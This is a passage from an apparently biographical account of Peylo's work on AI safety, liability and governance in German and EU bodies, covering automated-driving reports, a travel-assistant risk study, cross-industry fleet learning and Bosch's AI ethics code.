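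A low rating also depends on a guess about how people will use a system. In acatech's *The systems need a regular technical examination* (2021), co-author Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, points out that people find uses nobody planned, including harmful ones. The criticality paper deliberately excluded illegal misuse and military use. In 2022 the security group and the platform's group on hostile environments addressed misuse in a white paper, described in acatech's *Protecting AI Systems, Preventing Misuse*. It argues for assessing the potential for misuse realistically and early enough to plan protection. The AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

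### Who pays for the damage

The criticality paper also sets out who should be responsible for harm. Its guiding criterion is who can best assess, bear and remove the risk, which varies with the parties involved.

Heesen and colleagues would let companies settle responsibility between themselves by contract, so a supplier could pass it to the company that uses the system. They make exceptions for personnel decisions, for systems that affect people's bodies, such as medical ones, and for critical infrastructure. A maker could not simply pass responsibility on to consumers, and where criticality is high, the maker would keep it unless the user acted criminally or with gross negligence. Public bodies would bear full responsibility for their systems and would have to be able to explain their decisions at any time.

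In February 2022 the platform held a mock trial in Berlin over damage caused by an autonomous vehicle. German law makes such a case easier than most for the injured person, because the vehicle's keeper is liable even without being at fault and compulsory insurance pays. The harder dispute comes afterwards, when the insurer tries to recover the money from the manufacturer and has to show that the vehicle was defective.

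The European Union's new Product Liability Directive should make such claims easier. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that the maker was at fault. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The court must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. Makers cannot exclude this liability by contract. For consumers, the directive goes further than the white paper, because it makes the maker liable for a defective product whatever its criticality.

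The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination, which the criticality paper counts among the main immaterial harms. A separate AI liability directive, proposed in September 2022, would have helped with such claims by letting courts presume, in certain cases, that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

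A job applicant unfairly rejected by a company's software must therefore rely mainly on national law. In Germany the employer has to disprove discrimination once the applicant presents facts that suggest it. Those facts are hard to find without knowing how the software ranks people, and the right to an explanation under the AI Act may be the applicant's best way to get them.

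## Peylo's own contributions and public statements, from 2019

Besides the certification white paper, Peylo co-wrote two mobility group publications that deal with safety: the group's first report, from June 2019, and a February 2021 plan for vehicle makers to share data on rare driving situations. He also spoke about safe AI outside the platform, always as a manager of a company that sells driver assistance systems and connected appliances.

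### The mobility group's report

*Auf dem Weg zu einem intelligenten Mobilitätsraum* (Hesse, Peylo and colleagues, 2019) names five fields for action: connections between transport systems, the availability of vehicles and infrastructure, the interaction of people and machines, safety, and the effects on society. The German Aerospace Center's library lists 23 authors, with Peylo second after Hesse. The list even includes editors such as Treugut, and the report does not credit chapters to individuals, so readers cannot tell from it which passages are Peylo's.

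The chapter on safety calls for continual safety checks while a learning system is running, because its behaviour is often hard or impossible to predict. In 2019 approval authorities had hardly any indicators for this. Most progress had been on simple tasks, such as recognising objects in single images from one camera, whereas a car in traffic has to follow several road users at once.

One of the report's ideas is "self-perception", in which a vehicle would assess its own condition, for example whether its data are intact, and compare the result with what other systems in similar surroundings report. If a car detects no stop sign at a junction where the previous five cars detected one, it has a reason to slow down, even though it has noticed nothing wrong. Such a mismatch could provide the trigger that the security group's technical fallback needs. The comparison works poorly if all six cars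 run the same software, because stickers on the sign that fool one car will probably fool the rest.

An attacker could also exploit systems that keep learning in traffic by staging situations until a car learns a dangerous response. Everyday driving could crowd out what such a system has learned about rare emergencies, and the paper calls for standards for learning that prevent this.

The report leaves most legal questions open, including whether the developer, the manufacturer or the user should be liable for damage, and whether learning systems need special insurance. It does call for people to be able to reverse a machine's decisions during operation. That is suitable for a route planner, but not for an emergency brake that acts in a fraction of a second.

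The report also discusses whether a car that cannot avoid an accident should hit an old person or a child. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already answered part of this question in 2017 by ruling out any choice based on personal characteristics such as age. A more useful example in the report is a junction where the traffic lights have failed. Drivers settle who goes first with a glance or a wave, and an automated car needs some other way to show what it is about to do.

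Public acceptance was far from certain. The report cites a 2017 survey by the bank UBS in which 54 per cent of 8,000 people did not want to fly without a pilot and only 18 per cent could imagine doing so. Hesse and colleagues hoped to win trust by dealing with ethical questions early and in public.

In the August 2019 press release, Treugut quotes Peylo as saying that AI can help reduce traffic jams, accidents and emissions, and that this requires intelligent connections between vehicles and infrastructure. He also announced that the group would design a platform to combine information from transport companies, travellers and infrastructure. In 2020 he added that the technology had to be easy to handle, robust and safe. In these brief remarks he named goals more than he explained how to reach them. The connections he called for also give attackers more ways in, and the mobility group turned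 to the security group on this issue.

### The travel assistant

The mobility group had illustrated its report with an imagined trip, "Carlas Reise" ("Carla's journey"), in which Carla Fuchs travels from her village in Brandenburg to an appointment in central Berlin. Her AI travel assistant first suggests her electric car. On the way, it receives information about new roadworks, predicts a delay of about an hour, directs her to a railway station and books her a forward-facing window seat. *Der intelligente Reiseassistent*, the Plattform Lernende Systeme's factsheet on the assistant, already listed secure communication networks and certification among the remaining steps.

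In June 2021, the two groups examined the risks together in *Mit KI sicher reisen*, which Hesse and Müller-Quade wrote with six co-authors. Peylo was not a co-author, although the scenario came from the group he co-led.

The assistant would hold Carla's name, payment details, discount cards, driving licence and preferences, along with a growing record of where she goes. It could start planning unprompted when her calendar or habits suggest a trip. Some of these data reveal more than they appear to. A request for a route without stairs, combined with an exact address, may identify one person, and always choosing buses and trains may suggest that someone has no driving licence.

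An attacker may be able to learn private information about Carla without breaking in. For example, an acquaintance who knows that she owns a car could ask the assistant for a route on her behalf. If it offers only public transport, even when driving would make sense, the acquaintance may conclude that she has lost her licence or is ill.

A rival company could attack the assistant's forecasts instead. When a train with 250 passengers is stuck, the assistant is supposed to recommend shared cars only to as many people as there are cars, so it has to estimate demand from requests before anyone has booked. If a station has 20 cars and the rival's program sends 200 false requests, the assistant may direct real travellers elsewhere while the cars stand idle. Terrorists might manipulate the assistant to gather a dangerous crowd in one place.

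Hesse and Müller-Quade want the data to stay with the companies that hold them, and each company to see only what it needs. The railway, for instance, does not need to know whether Carla owns a car. Pseudonyms would make it harder for companies to build a profile of her, and software would look for abnormal request patterns. A trusted third party would show Carla who was using her data and for what. The operator could admit only transport companies with certified information security.

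Requiring every user to log in with an electronic identity card would stop the acquaintance and most of the false requests. But it would also make it harder to plan a trip for a child or for a relative without internet access, and someone would have to keep the users' names from the transport companies. The authors compare three solutions, from a strict identity check to none at all, without choosing one.

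They also advise travellers to give vague addresses and few personal wishes where possible. This protects privacy but limits the tailored service the assistant is meant to provide, and it leaves travellers to make up for weaknesses in the design. The paper does not settle who gets the last shared car or who pays when a malfunction causes damage.

### Sharing rare driving situations

Peylo had a more prominent part in the mobility group's other project on safety, as the second-named author, after Hesse, of its white paper, *Potenziale für industrieübergreifendes Flottenlernen* (February 2021). The paper starts from road tests in which automated driving worked in more than 99 per cent of situations. But a car that handles exactly 99 per cent of situations correctly has only about a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of completing a journey of 100 independent situations without a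 mistake. Most mistakes cause no accident, but a fleet of millions of cars will regularly make some that do.

Many of the failures occur in "corner cases", situations so rare that developers have not trained or tested the system for them. The paper's examples include a kangaroo on a German road, a flooded street and a poster of people that a car mistakes for pedestrians. Some are hard only because examples are scarce, but others stay hard however many examples engineers collect, so sharing data will not solve those.

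Some carmakers already use fleet learning within their own fleets. Their cars record data, and the company picks out situations it has too few examples of, retrains its model, tests it and sends the update to every car. Hesse and Peylo propose doing this across the industry, with carmakers sharing their data so that they encounter rare situations sooner. For example, if a situation occurs once in 100 million kilometres, a maker whose cars drive 10 million kilometres a year will see it once every ten years on average, while ten such makers sharing data will see it about once a year.

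Companies would deposit recorded or simulated corner cases on the proposed platform. A maker would upload its model, and a neutral operator, such as one of Germany's technical inspection bodies (TÜV), would test it on these cases and report how robust it was. The maker would not have to see the recordings, which may show identifiable people. Robust models would earn a seal, and users' fees would cover the costs.

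The platform would also supply training data. If makers can train on the cases used in the test for the seal, a good result may show only that the model was trained on those cases, so the operator would have to keep some of them secret. Sharing data also increases the danger of the poisoning attacks that the security group had described, since a hidden trigger in common training data could reach several makers' fleets at once.

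Differences between sensors are another obstacle. A recording from one car may be of little use to another whose cameras and laser scanners differ in type or position. A more abstract description, such as "pedestrian steps out from behind a bus", is easier to transfer but leaves out the detail needed to train a perception system.

Peylo and his co-authors wanted a private consortium to support the platform, which fits badly with a neutral operator. If carmakers dominated the consortium, they would benefit from a seal that was easy to earn. Six of the paper's ten authors, including Peylo, worked for companies that supply technology to the industry. However, the paper did not call for a purely voluntary scheme. The inspection company TÜV Süd had started a similar one, OpenGenesis, in 2019, but it lacked strong backers among carmakers and suppliers. Hesse and Peylo therefore argued that companies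 would be more willing to join if the platform's service was required, for example as a basis for vehicle approval.

### The European expert group

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI. Peylo was a member for Bosch, and Philipp Slusallek, a co-author of the fleet-learning paper, also belonged to it. The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They take the law as given and develop the other two parts into seven requirements:

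- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability.

Each requirement comes with questions that a company can ask its own developers. The questions on robustness, for example, cover how an attacker might manipulate the system and whether it has a fallback plan. The guidelines were voluntary and set no penalty for a company that answered the questions badly.

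Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in Mainz and a member of the group, attacked the result in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as soon as it appeared. He called it "ethics washing" and complained that industry dominated the group, which had only four ethicists. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. According to Metzinger, industry representatives and others insisted on removing the term, and the published text used "critical concerns" instead.

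Despite his criticism, Metzinger considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. The group also returned to the issue in June 2019, when its policy recommendations called for a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale. His criticism of the process still matters, because companies should not be able to soften limits on their own products behind closed doors. But he was writing about the industry members collectively, and his article does not show what Peylo argued for.

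The same caution applies to Peylo's other memberships. He sat on the steering committee of the German standardisation roadmap for AI, which the standards bodies DIN and DKE published in November 2020 for the economics ministry. The roadmap called for a basic IT security standard for AI systems and a practical first check of their criticality. Both are close to the security group's proposals. Hesse and Peylo cite the roadmap to support their own call for common standards.

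Outside the platform, Peylo also worked on the Charter of Trust, a cybersecurity alliance that Siemens and other companies founded in 2018. Its principles include security by default and responsibility for security throughout the supply chain. The supply-chain principle matters for AI because a carmaker may buy a camera, its software and the software's training data from three different companies.

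### Digital Trust and Bosch's AI code

Bosch published its code of ethics for AI in February 2020, while Peylo headed its AI centre. The code's central rule is that people must retain control over decisions that AI makes about them, and the code distinguishes three forms of control. In the first, AI only assists a person, who decides. In the second, AI decides but a person can override it at any time, as with a parking assistant. In the third, used for systems such as emergency brakes that leave no time to intervene, engineers set the limits in advance and check afterwards whether the system stayed within them.

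The third form covers the case that the mobility group's demand for reversible decisions did not address. It is also the weakest form, because the person in the car has no control. The outcome depends on whether the engineers chose the right limits and tested them properly.

By October 2022 Peylo was in charge of Bosch's Digital Trust project. He presented his slides, *Digital Trust as new Approach to AI Governance* (Peylo, 2022), at a summit of the German electrical engineering association VDE and at a conference for the car industry in Baden-Württemberg. He begins by claiming that trust in the "internet of things", meaning everyday devices connected to the internet, is broken and that legislators are responding with stricter rules. He then says that the Commission's draft of the AI Act adopts the expert group's view of trustworthy AI, and he counts both security and safety as parts of robustness.

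The Mirai malware attacks of 2016 support the first claim. Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, largely by trying factory passwords, and used them to disrupt major websites. Buyers had no practical way to tell which devices were secure. In his next step, Peylo also describes a success for a group he had belonged to, because the law was about to require much of what the group's guidelines had only recommended.

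When a law requires "robustness", engineers still have to work out what to test. For example, a factory robot with a camera might have to stop its arm when a person comes near. The company first has to turn the legal word into a specific requirement, such as that the arm stops in time even in poor light or with a dirty lens. It then needs a test with a pass mark. If the arm passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Finally, it has to keep the evidence and repeat the test after each software change.

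The figure holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Because Peylo counts security as part of robustness, the company would also need tests by people who try to defeat the system.

Bosch had a commercial interest in this approach, because strict rules may keep out smaller competitors for whom such tests cost more per product. This interest does not make the tests less useful to buyers, but it is a reason for someone other than the maker to check the results.

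In 2024, when Peylo was still speaking on AI governance, his former group and members of the security group examined trust in AI from the users' perspective. The Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Vertrauen in KI-basierte Mobilität* (2024) argues that trust rests mainly on personal experience and emotion, and that developers must therefore involve users. Product tests can give people grounds for trust, but passengers who have never ridden in a driverless bus may still refuse to board one that has passed every test.
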